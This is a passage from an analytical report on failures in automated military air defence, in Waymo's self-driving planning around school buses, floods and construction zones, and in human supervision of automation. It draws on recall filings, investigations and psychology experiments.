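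- **Exposure.** Not every sortie came near a Patriot, but there were about 60 fire units, and the board estimated that their possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, which gives the software many more chances to err.
- **Repeated errors.** A jet that looks like a missile to one radar may look like one on every sweep, or to the next battery along its route. Errors therefore come in clusters, and averages say little about any one night.
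- **Human judgement.** An alarm is not yet a shot. A crew may reject it, at least when it has time and other information.

The ratio of friends to enemies also changes from hour to hour. In an attack with 50 missiles and 500 friendly aircraft in the air, the classifier that errs once in 1,000 would raise about 50 correct alarms and an average of 0.5 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be for a friendly aircraft. The board noted that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic design like the Patriot's. In the 2003 war, that design operated among thousands of friendly aircraft, where the same accuracy gave much worse results.

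Firing can be the right choice even when a high share of alarms are false. Suppose a missile would kill 20 people and a friendly jet carries two. If the interceptor always hits and each death counts equally, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above one in eleven. In the table's first row, that chance is 18%, so the crew should fire even though the target is probably a friend. This holds only if the crew has no time to find out more. A few more seconds of observation, or a call to a neighbouring unit, could help more than a better classifier.

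### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed one jet moments after its two crew members ejected. Both survived. The second missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

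The strike group was under attack that night from the Houthi forces in Yemen. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, it had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones. The crew of the Gettysburg mistook the first jet for another Houthi cruise missile. A returning jet does resemble an attacking missile in some ways, since both fly towards the carrier, often at low altitude.

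Nearly every source of evidence about the aircraft's identity had weakened before USS Gettysburg fired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, including old data staying on the screen and replies not matching tracks from other units. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks, and Marine Corps Times reports that it went down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble.

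The operators on watch did not know about the IFF fault. The shift had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators saw them as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). A broken check is worse than no check in this case, because operators who believed IFF was working would treat a missing reply as a reason for suspicion.

Observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. In the terms of the calculation above, they had set the number of friends in the air to zero, so anything still flying towards the carrier had to be an enemy, however poorly the other evidence fitted. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog's reconstruction and so a weak source, adds that ships under attack must engage anything "not positively identified as friendly". If that was the rule, a jet labelled "unknown"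 was in danger of being shot down.

The air-defence plan for that night also lacked full approval and had not reached every unit. When the Houthis responded to American strikes sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the group, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. One official told investigators that a two-day group exercise had left no time to repeat anything that didn't work.

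U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's own summary, makes the failure seem almost entirely human. It cites too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup for the captain and poor cohesion across the group, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. But one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, as TWZ reports.

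The investigators held the captain responsible. They found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The technical failures meant that the crew had to look harder, but several pieces of data still showed that the jets were friendly.

The Gettysburg incident differed from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which the software supplied a false and specific label and a crew with almost no other information accepted it. On the Gettysburg, the system failed to supply a label that it should have, and people judged the aircraft to be a threat without it. The board's main remedy for the Patriot had been more human control over firing. A person did make the decision to fire on the Gettysburg, but IFF and shared tracks, the other two things that the board wanted repaired, had failed again. One incident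 in a different service can't show that the remedy was wrong, but it does show that a captain with authority over the weapon can protect friendly aircraft only as well as his information about nearby aircraft allows.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It gave no cause and said the incident was under investigation.

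Later accounts differ on whether "air defences" meant a ground battery or a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who believed that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Wall Street Journal sources who knew of the initial reports said that a single Kuwaiti jet had fired three missiles, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026).

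According to early rumours, a ground-based system was responsible, and Kuwait does own Patriots. 19FortyFive's *The End of 104-0* still lists Kuwaiti surface-to-air missiles as a possible cause. Laird's opinion piece, *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, describes air-defence operators mistaking the jets for Iranian threats on a cluttered radar picture, and draws lessons from that account.

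The physical evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the missiles came from the fighter rather than the ground. Video showed one F-15E spinning to the ground with its engines on fire and its vertical tails destroyed. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* explains that this fits a small missile from behind better than a large one from the ground. The survival of all six crew members also suggests that the fighter was responsible. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the crews may have had no radar warning of the attack.

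Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported on 24 September that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The 5 October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cited the March statement for these three losses and named neither a weapon nor a cause. The case is therefore not evidence that automation failed. If a pilot fired the missiles, the decision probably had little in common with a Patriot's automatic mode. If a ground battery fired them, investigators would still need to establish its operating mode and the label on its display before blaming the software.

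Investigators were reportedly checking whether IFF had worked, whether Kuwait knew the American flight routes, whether the two forces were communicating, and whether the mass of radar and jamming signals had interfered. Nearly the same questions applied in 2003. A fighter pilot and a Patriot crew need the same facts about an unidentified jet, and both can be unable to get them.

On the previous morning, an Iranian drone had hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to an Army report obtained by the Associated Press and described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). About 21 hours separated the two events, though some accounts make them seem closer.

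Kuwaiti forces were on high alert after the strike, according to Aktuálně.cz. People who have just seen a real attack get through are likely to accept weaker evidence before firing, which amounts to lowering the threshold on a classifier. That may be sensible when more attacks are coming, but it also makes them more likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Nobody has yet shown publicly that this happened over Kuwait.

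### What learned classifiers change

Small drones are harder to identify. They are slow, fly low and reflect little radar energy, so speed and altitude limits that filter out birds may filter out many drones too. Most carry no military transponder. Makers of anti-drone weapons therefore use machine-learning classifiers trained on radar echoes, camera images or radio signals. For instance, a spinning rotor makes a radar echo flicker rapidly in a way that a flapping wing does not, and a model can learn that difference.

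The same approach could help with jets. The blades of a jet engine also leave a pattern in a radar echo, so software can sometimes recognise the type of an aircraft that is not answering IFF. Such a check might have distinguished the Tornado from a missile. It would be less useful in a war where both sides fly the same type, because the pattern doesn't show which side an aircraft belongs to.

In 2007, Hawley criticised the Patriot's developers for continuing to pursue technical solutions, including artificial intelligence and recognition of silent aircraft, instead of telling operators about the errors that remained. The system as a whole, crew included, was still unreliable at classification. Testers could describe the Patriot's weakness in a sentence, because it confused certain aircraft with certain missiles. A warning to operators is harder to write for a learned classifier, whose errors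 may depend on combinations of angle, weather and background that have no simple description.

Its confidence scores can also mislead. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of drones and birds, and 97 in 100 of the training objects that score 97% are drones, which is odds of about 32 to 1. At a base where birds outnumber drones by 1,000 to 1, the same score means odds of about 32 to 1,000, or a 3% chance of a drone. Engineers can correct for this if they know the local ratio, but that ratio changes when an attack begins, at a time the enemy chooses.

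False alarms may matter less when a jammer is used on a bird, but they matter more when the weapon fires and when friendly drones or low-flying helicopters share the air. A classifier can label only what the sensors have detected, so it cannot help with a drone like the one at Port Shuaiba.

Little public evidence shows how often these classifiers make mistakes in combat. An accuracy figure from a demonstration can't establish this, for the reasons in the table above. A useful test would measure false alarms per day of operation and missed drones separately, at a site that supplied none of the training data, with realistic numbers of birds and friendly aircraft. It would also include drones that the enemy had altered since the classifier was trained. The published accounts of the incidents on the Gettysburg and over Kuwait do not identify a learned classifier as a cause, so they don't provide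 the missing evidence.

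## How a self-driving car plans the wrong manoeuvre

A self-driving car can recognise everything around it and still make a dangerous move, because its software must also predict what other road users will do and choose a manoeuvre that serves several goals, such as keeping clear of people, obeying traffic rules and not blocking other vehicles. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In the cases that Waymo later explained, the car had correctly slowed or stopped for the bus, then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

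### Weighing one goal against another

Prediction software usually gives several possible futures for each road user, with a probability for each future. For a bus at the kerb, it might give a 90% chance that the bus will stay there for the next few seconds and a 10% chance that it will pull out. The planning software then generates possible manoeuvres, scores each one against these predictions, and picks the one with the best total score. It does this many times during a single stop, so a car that is waiting correctly can move off as soon as one estimate changes.

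Engineers can make some goals absolute, but not every traffic rule. A car that never crossed a solid line would get stuck behind a broken-down truck. Planners therefore often let a car break a minor rule when obeying it would be worse. This is sensible as long as they don't weigh the rules that should be absolute against other goals.

Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 10 to passing a school bus with its stop arm out, and a penalty of 20 to blocking a bus or fire engine whose driver wants to move. It multiplies the second penalty by *p*, the probability that the driver wants to move. The penalty for waiting is then 20*p*, so the car drives on whenever *p* is above one half. If the prediction software puts *p* at 0.2, the penalty for waiting is 4 and the car stays. If an update raises the estimate to 0.6, the penalty for waiting rises to 12 and the car passes the school bus illegally,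 although the penalty for doing so is still 10.

These numbers are invented, and a real planner is far more complicated. Still, Waymo's account of its own fault has the same form.

### The August release

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars already had features meant to stop them impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September, the software sometimes calculated that a car yielding to a school bus might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car on to get out of the way.

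A school bus with its stop arm out should be one of the easiest vehicles on the road to predict. Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on automated vehicles for about 30 years, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the bus won't move until its door has closed and its signals are off. The bad prediction did harm only because the planner could prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped. That weakness existed before the August release, but by Waymo's account it had no effect on school buses until the predictions changed.

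The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car stopped, drove around the front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and then passed the stop arm on the other side. It isn't clear whether these were the same event. A media report of the Atlanta case led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

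Engineers can miss a fault like this if they judge a new predictor mainly by its average accuracy. Suppose they test it on 100,000 predictions, of which only 50 concern stopped school buses. The old version makes 5,000 errors, including one about a school bus, and the new version makes 4,000, including 20 about school buses. The update improves average accuracy by making a fifth fewer errors overall, but it makes twenty times as many errors about school buses.

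The obvious safeguard is to replay recorded encounters with school buses through each new release and check what the car would do. This covers only the situations that somebody thought to keep, and each replay has to run long enough, because a car that waits correctly for five seconds may move off after ten. Waymo may have missed the fault because much of the testing for a release dated 20 August would have fallen in the summer holidays, when few school buses run, but this is only a guess.

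### What the November fix covered

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board reviewed the problem, along with figures on how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. None had to go to a garage, and all had the new software by the time Waymo filed the report on 10 December.

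With the new software, the planner no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. In the invented example, the planner would no longer weigh the school-bus rule against anything else. This is a better repair than adjusting the prediction, because the car should stay stopped however wrong the prediction is. But it helps only if the software recognises the bus and its signals. The recall report doesn't mention reversing the August change in prediction, so the same kind of error could still affect decisions that don't involve school buses.

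Waymo says that the recalled behaviour caused no collisions, and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. How well this protects a child depends on the car's speed. At 5 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in under 40 centimetres. At 20 mph it needs nearly 6 metres, even if it brakes the instant a child appears. A child who steps out from in front of a bus may be much closer than that, and the car's sensors cannot detect the child through the bus. The law requires drivers to stop because they can't count on seeing a child in time.

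Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos, since many of them show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed. A car that has not yielded to a bus can't be driving on because it has waited too long. His post is openly hostile to Waymo, but other evidence also suggests that there was more than one cause:

- **Dates.** The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases there "since May". If any of them happened before the August release, that release can't have caused it.
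- **Counts.** Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. But the Austin school district alone had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, according to Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo. Some of these may not have led to a citation, so this is weaker evidence than the dates.

The incidents also continued. The Austin district told CBS News that its 20th citation came after Waymo had said the problem was fixed (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation.

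### The wrong answer in Austin

The best documented of the later incidents happened on 12 January 2026, when a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to drive past a school bus in Austin. The car had stopped across from the bus on a road with no central divider. While it waited, three cars overtook the bus. The software then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed the bus before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March.

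This incident differs from the fault behind Waymo's recall, because nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software moved the car to get it out of the bus's way. The car had stopped correctly, but the software needed the agent to confirm what it had detected. Once it accepted the agent's answer, it treated the scene as having no school bus with active signals and no longer kept the car stopped. The November fix could therefore have worked as Waymo intended and the car would still have driven on.

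The question was also poorly worded because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and the agent had no way to say which. A safer design would compare the answer with what the cameras show. If the software had already detected flashing red lights or an extended arm, it could keep the car stopped until it no longer detected them, or send the question to a second person. Some cars would then wait needlessly behind parked buses, but those delays would be far less serious than a child's death.

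In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote assistant used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of each incident, along with the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. Investigators need this information because a video of a car passing a bus looks much the same whether the software missed the stop arm, predicted that the bus was about to leave, or received a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

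### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

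A recall query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Without that number, it is hard to judge how well the fix worked from the fact that most incidents came after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between the wide release and the end of the update, and 30 afterwards. If the 30 were spread over the following year, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters. If they all happened in the first four months, before the citations stopped, it fell by only about a fifth. The fleet's weekly mileage also grew from about two million in October 2025 to over four million by March, so the rate per mile would have fallen further in either case.

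Austin's public count suggests that the fix had some effect. The district documented 19 incidents between the start of the school year and 24 November, but only four more in the next two months, which included the Christmas holidays. Most of Austin's known incidents came early and most of NHTSA's came late, so NHTSA must have counted many that are not in Austin's public count.

Waymo's claim about citations is also encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and reports it. Austin's buses carry cameras that do this, but a violation near a bus without one may leave no evidence. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. The fix and Waymo's later changes probably reduced the problem, but the November update did not end it. The publicly documented incidents suggest that recognising the bus's signals was at least part of the remaining problem. The query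 in January was about this, and Koopman reports that Waymo told an Austin television station it had been collecting data with the school district on "various light patterns and conditions".

### Floodwater and closed freeways

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 involved bad plans of other kinds, and Waymo blamed neither on a recent update. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The planner chose the wrong response to a hazard that the software had recognised well enough, and predicting other road users had little to do with the failure.

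The car probably slowed down as a compromise between driving through the water and stopping. It could drive through if the water was shallow, and stopping on a fast road might have caused a rear-end collision, but it had to stop if the water was deep. Slowing makes sense as a way to gain time for a closer look, but if the software never uses that time to decide to stop, the car still drives into deep water at a lower speed.

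The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to tighten the limits on where and in what weather its cars could drive, so that they would avoid fast roads that might flood. The company described these limits as "additional", which implies that it already had some and that the car had met the flood within them. The operational design domain had therefore also failed, because it included a road that the car could not handle that day. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

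The other recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. The cars had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

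On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A planner can easily make the first mistake, because a closed lane is often empty and so rates as safer than a lane full of traffic, unless the planner gives the cones a lot of weight.

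These events brought the total to at least 13 entries in under six weeks. The first response had dealt with scheduled closures that had signs at the ramp, but the cars in May entered from the next lane. Seven entries in one day also show how a fleet's errors differ from those of human drivers. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars share software, so a scene that misleads one is likely to mislead the others until somebody intervenes.

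Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. The software update that followed in June improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down whenever it detects that it may already be in a construction zone. This last change is the most robust of the three, because it can help even when the car entered the zone for a reason nobody anticipated. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

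| Recalled behaviour | What failed | Interim remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on past school buses | Prediction, and a weighting that let the error override the duty to stay stopped | No limit on service; new software from 5 November |
| Entering floodwater | The choice of response to a detected hazard, and the limits of the design domain | Tighter weather limits and changes to maps |
| Passing ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Recognition | Restrictions on freeway driving until Waymo improved its handling of known closures |
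| Driving between cones in the Bay Area | Goal-weighting, recognition, or both | Restrictions on freeway driving until Waymo found and addressed the causes |

### Why Waymo kept driving at school times

Waymo narrowed the operational design domain for floods and freeways within a day of the events that prompted the change, but it refused to do so for school buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Stopping for those eight hours a day, including both rush hours, would have reduced service far more than avoiding flooded roads. Waymo said that its software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

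Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. If that is true, taking them off the road at school times could make children less safe, because people would drive themselves on some of those trips. An assistant chief of the district's police said the department had issued more than 7,000 violations to human drivers for passing school buses, compared with 24 to Waymo.

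Koopman compares the figures by vehicle instead. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so 24 violations come to 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly one per 100 human-driven cars. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, since a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. NHTSA's estimates for October 2025 imply about 1,000 miles per car per week, perhaps four times what an ordinary American car covers. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. The adjusted figure is still rough, and most of the violations came before the fix, so it can't settle whether Peña was right about the updated cars. The useful figure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, and in December NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had.

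The district's police also said that about 98% of drivers who received a violation that semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars kept committing violations after the company knew about the problem, although a fix that works reaches every car within days.

Waymo also had options between carrying on and shutting down for eight hours. Koopman suggests avoiding scheduled bus stops around the times when buses use them, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading children, whatever its lights appear to show. The second idea is more attractive because it needs no timetable and doesn't require the car to read the signals correctly. It would sometimes leave a robotaxi waiting behind an empty parked bus until a person could confirm it was safe to pass. The car would still have to recognise the bus, and that person would have to give the right answer. Even so, the idea would have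 had few drawbacks beyond delays, and Waymo should have adopted it or something like it as a temporary measure once incidents continued after the November fix.

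## Why a human supervisor often fails to catch the error

Uber, Tesla and the US Army each relied on a person to make up for weaknesses in their software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The Uber operator in Tempe made an error of omission when she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late. The Patriot crews in Iraq were watching their screens, but they made errors of commission by acting on false labels.

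Psychologists call the habits behind such errors automation complacency and automation bias. In automation complacency, a supervisor pays less attention as a machine keeps working without error. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the situations they did not foresee. An operator who rarely controls the plant loses the skill, but usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant is harder to control than normal. The operator also needs time to work out from a display what the plant has been doing.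 Even when nothing has visibly gone wrong, the operator has to check the work of a machine that was installed because it does the job better than a person. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) apply this to air defence in *The Human Side of Automation*. They expect that operators who become supervisors will lose track of what is happening around them and that their skills will decay.

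Watching is also difficult in itself. During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing targets, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why. In his experiment, reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double jump, which happened about a dozen times every half hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that, even though they had nothing else to do and knew that another jump would come within minutes.

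Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how people supervise automation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers also had to notice when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Other volunteers, who had only the gauges to watch, caught nearly all the failures. People therefore supervise better if the machine's failures keep them aware that it is fallible, and if they have no competing tasks. The experiment may understate the problem in real systems, since even its more reliable automation missed about one fault in eight.

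### When a better machine makes the pair less safe

Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles, and an alert driver catches 99.9% of these errors. The driver misses one in 1,000, or one error per million miles. Engineers then improve the system until it errs only once every 10,000 miles. The driver now has less reason to watch and catches 98%. That means missing one in 50, or one error per 500,000 miles, which is twice the earlier rate even though the system makes a tenth as many errors.

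The rate of uncaught errors is *e* × *m*, where *e* is the machine's error rate per mile and *m* is the share of errors the driver misses. The improvement divided *e* by 10 but multiplied *m* by 20, so the rate of uncaught errors doubled. The driver would have had to catch 99% of the machine's errors to keep the rate the same as before.

The table extends the example to better machines. All the catch rates are invented. The second column shows how often a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would encounter an error.

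| Machine errs once per | Driver meets an error every | Share the driver catches | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | Month | 99.9% | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 10 months | 98% | 1 per 500,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 8 years | 80% | 1 per 500,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | 83 years | 50% | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |
| 10,000,000 miles | 830 years | 0% | 1 per 10,000,000 miles |

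With these numbers, the pair gets less safe before it gets safer as the automation improves. Hawley calls the stretch between manual control and reliable automation the "dangerous middle ground", where the machine still needs help but the human is no longer well placed to give it. The pair is safest in the last row, where the driver contributes nothing.

The example assumes that every uncaught error does the same harm, that the driver is equally likely to catch any kind of error, and that the driver never spoils a manoeuvre the machine was getting right. The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. An attentive person would easily have recognised a woman pushing a bicycle, but fog that blinds a car's cameras also makes it hard for the driver to see.

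The most important assumption is how quickly the driver's attention falls as the machine improves. If the driver's catch rate had fallen only to 99.5%, the better machine would have halved the number of uncaught errors. The NTSB reviewed this research after the Tempe crash and found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. That supports the assumption that attention falls, but there is little public evidence of how quickly it falls for drivers on ordinary roads.

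### Experiments with drivers

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people in a motorway simulator took to resume driving when the car periodically asked them to. Drivers with no other task took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and those who were reading took 6.1. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 26. The drivers faced no danger and had no reason to hurry, so these times are a poor guide to emergencies, but they show how much people differ.

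*"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (Christian Gold and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator experiment in which 32 people were busy with a task on a screen when an alarm gave them either five or seven seconds to take over before the car reached a hazard. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally responded worse. A driver who brakes or swerves quickly may therefore not yet have understood the scene.

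Both experiments used an alarm. A Level 2 driver often gets none, because the software hasn't detected its own mistake. Trent Victor and colleagues tested the harder task of supervising without an alarm in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one people, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some of them had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Many seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

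People on a test track may trust the organisers to keep them safe, so the 28% figure may be too high for real roads. Still, the 98% catch rate in the example above looks optimistic by comparison.

A driver's attention can also decline over weeks of using automation. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety lent cars to 20 volunteers. After a month, drivers whose cars could control both steering and speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as at the start. The sample was small, but a one-afternoon safety test would miss this effect.

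### The operator in Tempe

The Uber operator had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in late 2017. Using video from inside the car, the NTSB found that she spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier.

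In the three minutes before the impact, the operator looked down 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and didn't look up for five seconds. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alarm even with a show playing. But before the collision, the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had sounded as soon as the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, a three-second response would have been too slow. Uber's design therefore depended on her noticing a hazard without any prompt, which people do badly.

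The operator deliberately broke Uber's rules by streaming a show, and she bears some responsibility for that. But Uber had made such a breach more likely and harder to catch. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet. This let the company run more cars, but it left nobody beside the operator to notice that she was watching her phone.

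Uber had cameras in its cars but seldom reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and the true number was probably higher. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

### Tesla drivers and Avride's monitors

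Professional operators at least have employers who can watch them. The owner of a driver-assistance car usually learns about the system by using it, and good performance encourages too much trust. Kahn and colleagues cite an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal US crash. He had become so comfortable with it that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He acknowledged that this was not a recommended use, so knowing the rule had not kept him attentive.

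NHTSA examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla's December 2023 recall update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with no training or test, and drivers could skip the written summary. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation that covered the update.

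The update has not obviously solved the problem, but recent crashes are difficult to interpret. In the Fairfield crash of 13 October 2026, the Tesla entered closed lanes of Interstate 80 at freeway speed, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Investigators have not confirmed that the driver was asleep with FSD engaged. If so, the car failed to respond to the closure, and it also failed to either keep the driver awake or stop in time. The car's data could show what the software was doing, according to Digital Trends.

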